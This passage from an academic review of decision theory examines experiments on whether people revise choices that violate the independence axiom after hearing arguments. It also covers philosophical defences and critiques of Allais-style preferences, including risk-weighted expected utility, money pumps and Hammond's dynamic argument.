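None of these experiments collected all of these data from the same people. For some purposes, it may not matter whether a person rejects an axiom or misunderstands it. Humphrey and Kruse point out that, by Gilboa's standard, a person who persists because they misunderstood the explanation still counts as choosing rationally. But that person has not judged the axiom, so their persistence is not evidence about whether people endorse it on reflection.

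### How often chance alone removes a violation

Suppose someone answers an Allais problem by tossing a coin for each part. Two of the four equally likely pairs of answers satisfy the sure-thing principle (both safer or both riskier), and two violate it. If people who violate the principle this way toss again for both answers, about half will satisfy it the second time and seem to have corrected themselves, even though they did not reflect.

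The baseline changes little if people have leanings. If a person takes the safer option with probability a in the first choice and b in the second, independently each time, they satisfy the principle with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) = ½ + 2(a − ½)(b − ½).

Suppose someone picks the safer option with probability a in the first Allais choice and b in the second, and the two choices are independent. They satisfy the sure-thing principle if they pick the safer option both times or neither time, which has probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This probability is exactly ½ whenever a or b is ½. Someone who leans towards the Allais pattern, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.3, still satisfies the principle 42% of the time.

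Chance can move people away from an axiom as well as towards it. If a person satisfies the axiom with a fixed probability q on each occasion, the probability of switching from compliance to violation is q(1 − q), the same as the probability of switching from violation to compliance. About as many people should therefore switch in each direction, however much q varies between them. An experiment that lets only violators choose again will show movement towards the axiom even if nobody has learned anything.

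Humphrey and Kruse let everyone choose again after the arguments, and almost equal numbers switched each way, with 32 people moving to compliance and 33 away from it. The 32 were 53% of the initial violators, close to the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. The 33 were only 38% of the initial compliers, which is lower than random choice by the whole group would predict (p ≈ 0.03), so some compliers must have had firmer views. Still, people's first answers hardly predicted their later ones, since 62% of the initial compliers and 53% of the initial violators satisfied the principle after the arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But two equally persuasive arguments could also have produced similar totals, if each pushed its readers away from their first answers.

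Chance does not explain the direction of the new violations. Of the 33 people who stopped complying, 31 adopted the Allais pattern and two adopted the reverse. If they had chosen between the two patterns at random, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million times. A general leaning towards the Allais pattern does not explain the split either. At most 38 of the 60 original violations followed that pattern, and at that rate 31 or more out of 33 would do so less than once in 10,000 times.

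The two reverse choices also give a rough estimate of how many people answered at random. Such people would have divided evenly between compliers and violators in the first round, and a quarter of those among the compliers would have landed on the reverse pattern in the second. Two reverse choices therefore suggest about eight such people in each group, in which case chance would explain only about four of the 32 corrections. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on so few cases. If the expected number of reverse choices was seven, about the highest figure compatible with observing two, chance would explain about 14 corrections.

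This estimate assumes that people who answer at random ignore the argument. Someone with no settled view might instead let the argument decide their answer. Calling that person either convinced or random would be misleading, because the argument did affect their answer, but the next argument may change it just as easily.

The noise baseline also weakens Humphrey and Kruse's reply that obedient subjects would have followed both arguments equally often. Two of the four possible pairs of answers count as following Savage's argument, and only one counts as following Allais's. Purely random answers would therefore give rates of 50% and 25%, compared with the actual 53% and 36%. Random answering was probably too rare to explain the whole gap, but it would have widened it in the direction that Humphrey and Kruse took as evidence against obedience.

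### Why the experiments disagree

Carelessness has opposite effects in the two main designs. Humphrey and Kruse asked people to make both choices again, so a person with no firm view could easily appear to revise. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, the original choices stayed in place unless the subject changed them, so a person who stopped paying attention appeared to persist. This makes the revision rates hard to compare, as do the differences in arguments and axioms.

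People who changed an answer in the laboratory could also have corrected a violation by accident. When two answers conflict with independence, changing either one removes the conflict, and only changing both leaves a violation. The control axioms therefore matter because they measure how often people revise for reasons unrelated to an axiom's merits. Subtracting the control rate leaves no revision to attribute to independence in the online experiment, but it leaves 14 percentage points to attribute to irrelevant alternatives in Bayle and colleagues' new sample.

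Random changes seem to be less common when people can see their earlier answers and keep them. Benjamin and colleagues' students almost never changed a consistent pair of choices into an inconsistent one. For the Bonn experiment, Herweg and colleagues' categories imply that at most 21% of the cases that began without a violation ended with one. The actual figure must be lower, because the residual categories used to calculate it also include people who violated the axiom from the start.

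Subjects may have left conflicts unresolved for reasons other than fatigue. In the version where making their own choices cost them $1, they revised something in 51% of conflicts with the axioms, compared with 63% in the main version. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that people who select a rule to save a dollar may think it is only mostly right, and so may want to keep their exceptions.

There is some evidence that subjects wanted to correct their choices for their own sake. Before the revision stage, they ranked having their revised choices count towards their payment against receiving an extra $1. For the independence axiom, 48% preferred to have their revisions count. Someone who revises only to please the experimenter has less reason to give up money for this. But the ranking does not show whether these subjects would have changed their choices or dropped the axiom, since they could have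 done either.

Persistence may also depend on whether a problem offers certainty. One of the three independence questions in the laboratory had no certain option, and subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 11 of its 22 conflicts. The other two questions each included a sure sum, and subjects did so in 11 of 37 conflicts on each. This difference fits Allais's view that some people value certainty and stand by that preference. However, the samples are small, and the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

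In the Bonn experiment, people who stood by their violations tended to have violated different axioms from people who corrected them. Among subjects whose violations were all intentional, 49% had violated branch independence and 44% had violated dominance. Among those who made only mistakes, the figures were 15% and 69%. Carelessness alone would not obviously produce this difference, but part of it comes from how violations were classified. A violation could count as intentional only if the person ended up declining the axiom, and subjects declined branch independence much more often than dominance.

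### Do people who understand more agree more?

Slovic and Tversky's understanding/acceptance principle holds that the better people understand a sound normative principle, the more they tend to follow it. If violations of an axiom come from confusion, they should be less common among people who reason well, and explaining the axiom should reduce them. The axiom itself may be at fault if the people who understand it best are the ones who reject it.

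Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, applied the principle to several tasks in which people commonly depart from a standard of good reasoning. They compared people who differed in cognitive ability and in their tendency to reflect, and tested whether arguments moved people towards the standard answer. In a book on individual differences in reasoning, Stanovich considers four other explanations for such departures: people made a slip, the task exceeded their mental capacity, the experimenters applied the wrong norm, or people interpreted the task differently. He concludes that these explain the departures on some tasks but not on all of them. Violations of independence therefore have to be examined separately, because they can't be assumed to have the same cause as other errors.

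Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, doubted that the principle could help decide between rival normative theories and found little evidence that anyone could apply it successfully. Applying it requires a measure of understanding that does not count agreement with an axiom as a sign of understanding. Even with such a measure, able people might follow an axiom because they have studied the theory or can guess what the experimenter wants.

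In their online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked subjects ten questions of the kind used in the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting first answer is usually wrong. They also asked separate questions to check whether subjects understood the experiment. Subjects with higher reflection scores were slightly more likely to select the independence axiom, but this relationship disappeared once Nielsen and Rehbeck controlled for understanding.

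The two measures then diverged when subjects faced conflicts with independence:

| Reflection score | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Dropped the axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 36% | 17% |
| Above average | 27% | 30% |

People who scored higher on the reflection questions were about as likely to drop the independence axiom as to follow it. Each extra correct answer was associated with about 13% lower odds of changing choices rather than dropping the axiom. If reflection led people to accept independence, higher scorers should have corrected their choices more often. These results are some of the best evidence that a number of people reject independence after thinking about it.

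Each extra correct answer to the questions testing understanding of the experiment was associated with about 21% lower odds of leaving a conflict unresolved rather than dropping the axiom. Understanding was not significantly associated with the odds of changing the choices rather than dropping the axiom. Some people who kept both the axiom and the conflicting choices had probably not understood what they were doing, which is another reason not to count them all as rejecting the axiom.

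Nielsen and Rehbeck caution that these are only correlations. Lower scorers may have accepted the rule's choices because they trusted it more than themselves, and higher scorers who still violated an axiom they had selected may have been an unusual group. One participant said the inconsistent lotteries were the ones that had "troubled me most to choose", and reported switching them all to what the rule would pick. This person seems to have used the axiom to help with a hard decision, which is a reason to follow it but not quite a judgement that their first choices were wrong.

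Response times don't show whether persistence reflects conviction, confusion or noise. People who changed their choices to fit independence took 28 seconds to make their first click, while those who dropped the axiom took 41. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the faster group may have had stronger preferences, because people often decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option. But people also decide quickly when they defer to a rule. The slower group may have been confused, nearly indifferent, or reconsidering the axiom. Those who left the conflict unresolved took 27 seconds, so there is no sign that they thought about it longer than those who changed their choices.

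### Violations that are hard to see

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may persist because they fail to recognise a violation even after it is explained. They point to dominance, independence and branch independence, whose rules involved compound lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. They cite evidence that people are worse at calculating the average payment of compound lotteries than of simple ones, and that people with higher cognitive ability are better at reducing compound lotteries to simple ones. They also cite wider research on complexity, including Ryan Oprea's 2024 paper "Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity". If difficulty causes many unusual choices, a person may keep violating an axiom without preferring to violate it.

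The laboratory results partly fit this explanation. Dividing the number of violations by the number of opportunities, subjects violated the axioms they had selected at these rates:

| Rules with mixtures | Violations | Rules without mixtures | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 49% | Consistency | 28% |
| Independence | 35% | Irrelevant alternatives | 17% |
| Branch independence | 24% | Transitivity | 15% |

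Consistency is the exception, since it is the simplest rule but subjects violated it more often than branch independence. The comparison is also rough because the questions differed in difficulty for other reasons. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that two of the transitivity questions included an option with a clearly higher average payment and less risk of a low prize. Violations on those questions were probably slips, which are easy to recognise and correct.

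Complexity cannot be the whole explanation. In the Bonn experiment, Herweg and colleagues tested branch independence without mixtures, and people still stood by most of their clear-cut violations. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study corrected most of their violations of reduction, so people can recognise at least some violations involving compound lotteries when the probabilities are simple.

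The complexity explanation also conflicts with Bayle and colleagues' other suggestion, that people reject independence as a norm, because someone who keeps their choices without seeing that they violate an axiom is not thereby rejecting it. Both explanations could be true of different people, and an experiment could distinguish them by testing the same axiom with easy and difficult gambles. If people persist because they are confused, they should do so less often when the gambles are easier, while people who reject the axiom should keep violating it and be able to say why.

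### The main experiments compared

The table covers experiments in which people could revise their choices. Where only violators could revise, movement away from the axiom is unknown.

| Experiment | What people saw or heard before revising | Did choices affect pay? | Who could revise | Principle tested | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCrimmon | Answers for and against the axiom, then an interview | Little or not at all | Everyone | Independence, among others | Towards |
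| Moskowitz | Answers for and against the axiom, then a group discussion | Little or not at all | Everyone | Independence | Towards, but many kept the Allais pattern |
| Slovic and Tversky, first experiment | An argument against their own choices | No | Everyone | Independence | Little; 17 of 29 ended with the Allais pattern |
| Humphrey and Kruse (2024) | An argument against their own choices | Yes | Everyone | Sure-thing principle | None overall; 32 people moved towards it and 33 away |
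| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory | A rule they had selected and how their choices broke it | Yes | Violators who had selected the rule | Independence, among others | Towards independence in 34% of conflicts |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online | The same | For one person in ten | Violators who had selected the rule | Independence | Towards in 31% of conflicts, the same as for the opposite rule |
| Bayle and colleagues, new sample | The same | Yes | Violators who had selected the rule | Irrelevant alternatives | Towards for 21% of violations, against 7% for the opposite rule |
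| Herweg and colleagues | Their own choices and what the axiom would choose | Yes | Everyone | Dominance, transitivity, consistency, branch independence | 30% of clear-cut violations corrected, 70% kept |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Their own conflicting choices side by side, with no argument | No | Everyone with a conflict, plus a check on consistent pairs | Six parts of independence | Towards; inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% |

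## Whether a considered violation of independence can be rational

Whether a considered violation of independence is a mistake depends on the argument for the axiom and the reasons for rejecting it, so counting people's answers cannot settle the question.

### The case for independence

The case rests on three premises, which are easiest to state for Savage's hundred tickets:

1. The organiser draws only one ticket, so the person receives only one of the possible results.
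2. How good that result is does not depend on what the other tickets would have paid.
3. A gamble matters only for the results it may bring, ticket by ticket, so a reason to prefer one gamble to another must come from tickets on which they pay different amounts.

Tickets 12 to 100 therefore give no reason to prefer either option. The two problems are identical on the other tickets, so the person should take the safer option in both or in neither.

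Nobody disputes the first premise, that only one ticket wins. A person who expects to feel regret may dispute the second, unless the table lists the regret as part of the result. But someone can accept both and still reject the third, because some features of a gamble depend on more than one ticket. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, and Gamble 2 does not because of ticket 1. Ticket 1 makes this difference only because tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000. If they paid nothing, neither gamble would guarantee a fortune.

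An opponent of independence can compare a lottery with a hundred tickets to the division of income among a hundred people. If someone cares about how the poorest fare as well as about the total, how much it matters to them to raise one person's income depends on what the other 99 have. A defender of independence will answer that all hundred people exist, while only one ticket wins, so nobody ever lives with the whole spread of results. The opponent can reply that the person has to choose before the draw, when all hundred results are still possible, and so must take them all into account together.

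### Allais's two reasons

Allais defended violations of independence mainly by appealing to the value of certainty. In Mongin's reconstruction, a very prudent person may sensibly take a guaranteed gain when one is available, but use a bolder criterion, such as average winnings, when neither option guarantees anything.

Whether a violation of independence can be rational depends on what the person values about certainty. Someone who values knowing exactly what they will get might prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble that pays $500,000 on 99 of 100 tickets and $2,500,000 on the remaining one. But that gamble dominates the certain sum, and Allais himself considered respect for dominance part of rationality. To be rational on his account, the person must therefore care about the guaranteed minimum rather than certainty itself.

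Even if the appeal of certainty is a good reason to violate independence, it covers only some of the violations. Mongin reports that MacCrimmon and Larsson still found violations when they replaced the certain option with suitable uncertain ones. Allais's broader reason was that the chances in a gamble can complement one another, so the value of an 11% chance depends on what the other 89% yields.

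Samuelson had accepted independence because a gamble's results are mutually exclusive. A defender of Allais can reply that the person holds all the chances together until the draw. The dispute about the third premise is the same one, over whether chances can complement each other in this way. Allais did not press the point. Mongin notes that Allais gave this reason for a different counterexample and left it out of several later texts.

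Mongin distinguishes a weak conclusion, that a rational person may depart from expected utility, from a strong one, that rationality sometimes requires it. Economists usually treat having a utility function as a matter of consistency and its shape as a matter of taste. If attention to certainty is also a matter of taste, Allais's reasons, even if good, support only the weak conclusion. Allais was tempted by the strong one, and wrote that some implications of the axiom could be "entirely irrational in some psychological situations". A defender of expected utility will reject even the weak conclusion because they consider independence itself a requirement of consistency.

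### Risk-weighted expected utility

Allais's reasons do not amount to a rule that a person could follow across many decisions. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends such a rule, called risk-weighted expected utility. Arrange a gamble's results from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, and let qⱼ be the probability of getting xⱼ or something better. The value of the gamble is

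u(x₁) + r(q₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(qₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The calculation starts with the worst result, which the person is sure to equal or beat. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r rises from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that the formula reduces to expected utility when r(p) = p. With r(p) = p², the person gives improvements less weight than their probabilities, so an even chance of 100 or 0 units of utility is worth only 25.

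In the Allais problem, let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $500,000 be x and that of $2,500,000 be 1, as before. With r(p) = p², the four gambles have these values:

- Gamble 1: x
- Gamble 2: 0.99²x + 0.10²(1 − x) = 0.9801x + 0.01(1 − x)
- Gamble 3: 0.11²x = 0.0121x
- Gamble 4: 0.10² = 0.01

The person prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 if 0.0199x > 0.01(1 − x), that is, if x is above about 0.33. They prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 if 0.01 > 0.0121x, that is, if x is below about 0.83. They therefore make both of Allais's choices for any x between these values.

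| Utility of $500,000 | Choices with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.33 | Gambles 2 and 4 |
| Between about 0.33 and 0.83 | Gambles 1 and 4 |
| Above about 0.83 | Gambles 1 and 3 |

The pattern appears because the value of an extra percentage point depends on the starting probability. Raising the chance of at least $500,000 from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199x to the value of a gamble, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds 0.0021x, about a tenth as much.

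The economist John Quiggin had proposed much the same formula in 1982 for gambles with known probabilities. Buchak adds the claim that a rational person may follow it. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) names three components of rational choice: utilities, probabilities and attitudes to risk. In her view, utilities express how much a person values the possible results, but they do not determine how the person should trade a better worst case against a better best case. Expected utility theory allows only one way to make that trade, and Arif Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, calls the assumption that excludes the others "global neutrality".

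Buchak's theory keeps part of the sure-thing principle. Changing a shared result cannot reverse a preference as long as the change leaves the order of the tickets, from worst to best, the same for both gambles. The Allais problem fails this condition. Tickets 12 to 100 are better than ticket 1 under Gamble 2, where they pay $500,000, but worse than ticket 1 under Gamble 3, where they pay nothing.

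The theory is also more permissive than Allais's defenders may want. If r(p) is the square root of p, a risk-seeking weighting, a person whose x lies between about 0.95 and 0.98 chooses Gambles 2 and 3, the reverse of the Allais pattern. Anyone who relies on the formula to defend the Allais pattern must either allow the reverse pattern too or explain why rationality forbids seeking risk. A cautious weighting also need not produce every well-known violation. Squaring, for example, never produces the common-ratio violation, because it reduces both sides of the second choice by the same factor, though other weightings do.

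### Objections from Pettigrew, Briggs and others

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats the value of an option as an estimate of the utility it will bring. Buchak illustrates his argument with a fair coin and three options: a bet on heads that pays 100 or nothing, the same bet on tails, and a guaranteed 50. Someone who maximises expected utility values all three at 50. Rhoda, an imaginary person named by Briggs who has r(p) = p², values each bet at 25 and the guaranteed sum at 50.

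If the coin lands heads, the bet on heads is worth 100 and the bet on tails is worth nothing. Rhoda's estimates are wrong by 75 and 25, and the squares of these errors add up to 6,250. The other person's estimates are both wrong by 50, so the squares add up to 5,000. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so Rhoda's estimates are worse whichever way it lands.

Buchak replies that Rhoda does not choose a dominated option, since she takes the certain 50. Rhoda would also refuse to count all errors equally, because she cares more about being close to the truth when the truth is bad. More fundamentally, Buchak denies that an option's value is an estimate. On her view, it ranks options as means to the person's ends. She concedes that her theory therefore cannot treat people as trying to estimate the value of their options accurately in the ordinary sense. Pettigrew's argument should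 trouble only those who already think that people are trying to do this when they value a gamble.

The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that Rhoda cannot simplify her decisions. For example, a frozen yoghurt may be cursed and may come with a topping. Someone who maximises expected utility can work out the average utility of the cases in which it is cursed, then ignore the details. For Rhoda, how much those cases contribute to the yoghurt's overall value can depend on what happens in the other cases.

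Buchak answers that Rhoda can still group cases when no case outside the group falls between its best and its worst. Every cursed yoghurt is worse than every uncursed one, so she can consider the curse separately, but not the topping. The same condition explains why she can't follow Savage's reasoning. Under Gamble 2, tickets 1 to 11 include both the worst result and the best, and the result on tickets 12 to 100 falls in between, so Rhoda can't set those 89 tickets aside and value the rest alone.

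A further objection comes from the philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who argue that the theory should apply to everything a person ultimately cares about, not to sums of money. Suppose money only raises someone's chance of a good life rather than a bad one. Every gamble then has just two final results, and any rising function r ranks gambles by the total chance of a good life. That chance is the average of the chances that the prizes bring, weighted by the probability of each prize, so the Allais pattern is impossible, just as it is under expected utility.

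A defender can say that money leads to many kinds of life, not only two. But then whether the theory permits Allais's choices depends on the details of those lives. Buchak (2017) answers Thoma and Weisberg in *Replies to Commentators*, and *No escape from Allais* (2019) lists technical and philosophical problems with her answers. The dispute is awkward for her because permitting Allais's choices is one of the theory's main attractions.

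### Redescribing the outcomes

Another way to defend choosing Gambles 1 and 4 is to keep the axiom but describe the outcomes differently. Someone who gets nothing in Gamble 2 has given up a sure fortune. If that is worse than getting nothing in Gamble 4, the two problems no longer have the same outcomes on tickets 1 to 11, and the choices violate no axiom.

The arithmetic shows how much work the regret has to do. Let it lower the utility of nothing in Gamble 2 from 0 to −d. The person then prefers Gamble 1 if

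x > 0.10 + 0.89x − 0.01d, so d > 10 − 11x.

They still prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 if x is below 10/11. For x = 0.9, d needs to exceed only 0.1, which is a tenth of the difference in value between nothing and $2,500,000. For x = 0.6, d needs to exceed 3.4, so the regret would have to matter more than three times as much as the largest prize. Regret is therefore a plausible explanation for people who were nearly indifferent, but a less plausible one for others.

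One can also remove the regret by giving the prizes to a charity and never telling the chooser the result. Someone who still takes Gambles 1 and 4 is not trying to avoid disappointment. They might say it would be worse for the charity to get nothing because of a reckless choice, even if nobody ever found out, but this relies on a judgement about responsibility rather than a feeling.

Broome allows one outcome to be split into two only if it is rational to prefer one of the two to the other. This rule leaves very little room for a rational violation of independence. If it is rational to care about having given up a sure fortune, the outcomes differ and the person obeys the axiom. If it is not, the outcomes are the same and the person has no good reason for the choices. This defence of the axiom depends on a judgement about what people may reasonably care about, which the axiom itself does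 not supply.

Savage had warned that unlimited redescription of outcomes would leave the theory empty, and Buchak calls this the problem of proliferation. If every result in every gamble counts as a separate outcome, and nothing restricts the utilities, an observer can represent the person as maximising expected utility with any probabilities. Buchak also objects that Broome's two cases leave out her own, in which a person has a reason that concerns the gamble as a whole and may not attach to any single outcome.

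Pettigrew found a way to attach it. He calculates how much each result contributes to Rhoda's valuation of a gamble, divides this by the result's probability, and calls the answer the utility of getting that result in that gamble. Rhoda then maximises expected utility by definition. Buchak accepts that the method is consistent and avoids proliferation, but she objects that the new utilities do not measure anything recognisable. Applying the method to Gamble 2, for a version of Rhoda with x = 0.6, shows what she means:

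| Result of Gamble 2 | Probability | Rhoda's weight | New utility | New utility after adding 1 to every original utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0 | 1.99 |
| $500,000 | 0.89 | 0.9701 | 0.654 | 1.744 |
| $2,500,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

On the original scale, winning $2,500,000 has a lower new utility than winning $500,000. Moving the zero point, which is arbitrary, gives winning nothing the highest new utility. Rhoda's preferences among gambles are the same in both columns, so we cannot tell from the new utilities which results she prefers. Pettigrew's method keeps the expected utility formula, but someone who wants to use the axiom to make choices must be able to identify the utilities beforehand.

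### The Allais problem in stages

So far, the person has chosen once, before the draw. Many defenders of independence argue instead from what happens when the same gamble unfolds over time. Let L again be a 10/11 chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing, and turn the first Allais choice into a decision tree:

- The organiser announces that the ticket is between 12 and 100 (an 89% chance). Rhoda receives $500,000.
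- The organiser announces that the ticket is between 1 and 11 (an 11% chance). Rhoda chooses between
  - $500,000, and
  - L.

A plan to take the $500,000 gives her the same chances as Gamble 1, and a plan to take L gives her those of Gamble 2. With x = 0.6, she values the two plans as follows:

| | Take $500,000 | Take L |
|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.600 | 0.592 |
| After learning that the ticket is between 1 and 11 | 0.600 | 0.826 |

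Rhoda wants to plan to take the $500,000, but if the choice arises she will prefer L. The guarantee that made the safe plan attractive covered the 89 tickets that the announcement has ruled out. An expected utility maximiser with the same x prefers L both before and after the announcement.

A naive chooser follows whatever plan looks best at the moment and ignores later changes of mind. Suppose Rhoda is naive and starts with Gamble 2. Before the announcement, she pays a small fee to exchange it for Gamble 1. If her ticket is between 1 and 11, she pays another fee to exchange the $500,000 for L. She has then paid two fees to end up with L, which she could have kept for nothing. If her ticket is between 12 and 100, she gets the $500,000 she would have had anyway, less the first fee. She is worse off on every ticket than if she had refused to trade. A series of trades like this is called a money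 pump.

A sophisticated chooser predicts her own later choices and treats them as fixed. Sophisticated Rhoda refuses the first exchange because she knows she would undo it. But suppose someone offers, for a small fee, to cancel her option of taking L. She accepts, because she prefers Gamble 1 less the fee to Gamble 2. She has then paid for something she could have had for nothing by declining the offer and taking the $500,000.

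Briggs uses a related problem in which someone offers Rhoda a small bonus if she hears the announcement before choosing between Gambles 1 and 2. Sophisticated Rhoda refuses both the bonus and the information, because she knows she would choose L after hearing the announcement. Accepting both and then taking the $500,000 would have given her Gamble 1 plus the bonus.

Buchak replies that this better course was never available to sophisticated Rhoda. At the start, she cannot choose what she will do later, and later she will want L. Buchak compares Rhoda's earlier and later selves to two people in a game, who may each do the best they can given what the other does and still reach a result that is worse for both. Most game theorists would not call either of them irrational. If the two selves are like separate people, nobody is to blame for the lost bonus.

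Buchak acknowledges that someone who accepts this reply cannot also hold that rationality applies to a person's conduct over time. Briggs can say that Rhoda is a single person who loses the bonus, though she could have taken each of the steps that would have earned it.

A resolute chooser avoids all these losses by picking the best plan at the start and keeping to it. Resolute Rhoda takes the $500,000 after the announcement and pays no fees, so she gets Gamble 1. But someone with the same tastes who first hears of the lottery after the announcement, and faces the same two options, takes L. The only difference is that Rhoda made a plan while tickets 12 to 100 could still win. The timing of her plan also matters, because if she had first thought about the problem a minute later, she would have had no plan to keep.

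### Hammond's argument and the ways to resist it

These examples follow from a general result. In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond derived independence from principles about choices over time. The argument requires three of them:

- *Consequentialism.* What a person chooses at a later point depends only on what is still possible from there. (The word has a different meaning in ethics.)
- *Dynamic consistency.* The person carries out the plan that they preferred at the start.
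- *Reduction of compound lotteries.* The person values a plan by the final probabilities of its results.

Suppose a person would choose p over q if these were the only options, and now faces a decision tree in which they reach that choice with probability α and otherwise receive r. By consequentialism, they still choose p when they get there, whatever r is. By dynamic consistency, they must have preferred the plan of taking p from the start. By reduction, they therefore prefer the mixture of p and r to the same mixture of q and r. Since r could be anything, their preferences satisfy independence.

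Samuelson gave what may have been the first argument of this kind at the 1952 Paris conference. Mongin records that Allais dismissed it as irrelevant. Later opponents of independence have taken it more seriously, and each has to deny one of the principles.

The economist Mark Machina rejected consequentialism in 1989, arguing that a person who cares about the whole spread of risks has no reason to ignore the ones they have already run. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. The daughter wins the toss, and the son asks for another, pointing out that his mother had preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat. The mother can sensibly refuse, because he has already had his chance. If Rhoda reasons as Machina proposes, she still compares 0.600 with 0.592 after the announcement. She wants the $500,000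 both before and after, so nobody can exploit her.

Followers of Broome can answer that the mother cares about fairness, and that "the daughter gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the daughter simply gets the treat". If so, she does not violate independence. The Allais problem has no second person with a claim to the prize, so a defender of Machina needs another explanation of why past risks should still matter, and of which ones do, since everyone has run many risks.

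The philosopher Edward McClennen, who developed the theory of resolute choice, also denied consequentialism. But his chooser may find L more attractive when she considers it alone, and takes the $500,000 because it is part of her plan. Sophisticated Rhoda keeps consequentialism and gives up dynamic consistency, since she cannot carry out the plan she likes best.

One can also deny reduction. Mongin says most theorists blame independence for the Allais pattern, and names Uzi Segal as an exception. Suppose Rhoda values the tree by working backwards. She replaces L with a certain sum she finds exactly as good, which has a utility of 0.826. The plan of taking L is then worth 0.6 + 0.11²(0.826 − 0.6), or about 0.603. This is more than 0.600, so she plans to take L and does so. Her plan and her choice agree, but she now values Gamble 2 at 0.592 when one draw settles it and at 0.603 when the draw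 has two stages. She must think that the staging matters even though every final probability is the same.

### Giving up ordering instead of independence

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared two ways to accommodate Allais's choices. One gives up independence but keeps ordering, which combines completeness and transitivity, and the other does the reverse.

He argued that giving up independence leads to incoherence in sequences of choices. His argument relies on replacing one option with another that the person finds equally good. After the announcement, for example, Rhoda is indifferent between L and a certain sum with a utility of 0.826. Before the announcement, if she accepts reduction, a plan to take that sum is worth 0.603 and a plan to take L is worth 0.592. The first plan is better than taking the $500,000, and the second is worse. A person who satisfies independence can exchange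 equally good options at the end of a tree without changing the value of the whole tree.

Someone could choose Gambles 1 and 4 without violating independence if they had no exact value for x and could say only that it lies between 0.85 and 0.95. Expected utility favours Gambles 1 and 3 if x is above 10/11, and Gambles 2 and 4 if it is below. Isaac Levi defended a rule that permits any option that is best for at least one value of x in the person's range. Under this rule, the person may take Gamble 1 in the first problem and Gamble 4 in the second. In the tree, both plans are permissible before the announcement, and both options remain permissible after it.

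This defence fits someone who finds the choices hard, but not someone who firmly prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and would pay to get them. It also permits the reverse pattern just as readily, so it does not explain why one pattern survived argument better than the other in Humphrey and Kruse's experiment.

Each position thus commits its holder to something that its opponents find hard to believe:

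| Position | What a person with that view does in the tree | What they must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Takes the same option before and after the announcement | A guarantee gives no reason beyond the separate results that make it up |
| Risk-weighted, sophisticated | Pays to cancel their own later option | A course of action may be unavailable although the person could take every step |
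| Risk-weighted, resolute | Takes the $500,000 | An earlier plan can justify passing up what now looks better |
| Machina | Takes the $500,000 | Risks that have passed can still shape what a person should want |
| Denial of reduction | Takes L | Staging matters even when final probabilities do not change |
| Redescription | Takes the $500,000 | It is rational to care enough about what one gave up |
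| Incomplete preferences | May take either | Choosing Gamble 1 need not mean preferring it |

Redescription further predicts that people who take Gamble 1 because of regret will stop showing the Allais pattern if the second choice also takes place in stages. A person with a ticket between 1 and 11 must then decide again whether to give up a sure $500,000, and if regret was strong enough to make them take Gamble 1, it should make them take the money here too.

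### Gustafsson's defence of money pumps

Johan Gustafsson argues against the rivals of expected utility in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*. A weaker version of the independence axiom, in which the shared result is a fixed outcome, is enough to exclude the Allais pattern. Under this version, someone who prefers the mixture containing p when the shared result is $500,000 must not prefer the mixture containing q when the shared result is nothing.

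In later work, Gustafsson defines a money pump as a case in which someone pays for what they could have kept for free, although they knew from the start which choices they would face. On this definition, sophisticated Rhoda is money-pumped despite her foresight, because she pays to cancel an option she could have declined to use. Refusing Briggs's bonus is different, since she only forgoes a gain. Gustafsson thinks that giving up a sure gain is not in itself a sign of irrationality, so the fee is the better example for his purposes.

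Critics object that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers can trap even a person with faultless preferences. In one such series, each offer adds to the money a person holds, but anyone who accepts every offer must return everything and pay a penalty. Gustafsson answers that although each offer looks worth accepting, rationality cannot require accepting them all. If the person would accept every later offer, accepting the first leads to the penalty, so they should refuse it. They may have to stop while a larger sum is still on offer, and so give up a sure gain, but nobody can force them to pay the penalty.

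He argues against resolute choice from a principle close to Hammond's consequentialism, that what is rational at one point in a tree depends only on what the person can still reach from there. Once the announcement has ruled out tickets 12 to 100, the reasons that favoured the safe plan no longer apply, and having adopted the plan is not a new reason to keep it. Rhoda also cannot escape by saying that she dislikes being exploited. By the time she has to choose, she may already have lost the chance to keep the money for nothing, and if her preference depended on that chance, she would be treating a past loss as if she could still avoid it.

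A resolute chooser can reply that this begs the question. She keeps to the plan because doing so gives her Gamble 1 without a fee, but under Gustafsson's principle, that does not count as a reason. People often carry out plans that have become unattractive, and being able to do this makes them better off overall. Gustafsson can answer that the benefit came from being disposed to keep the plan, and that a disposition to act irrationally may be useful.

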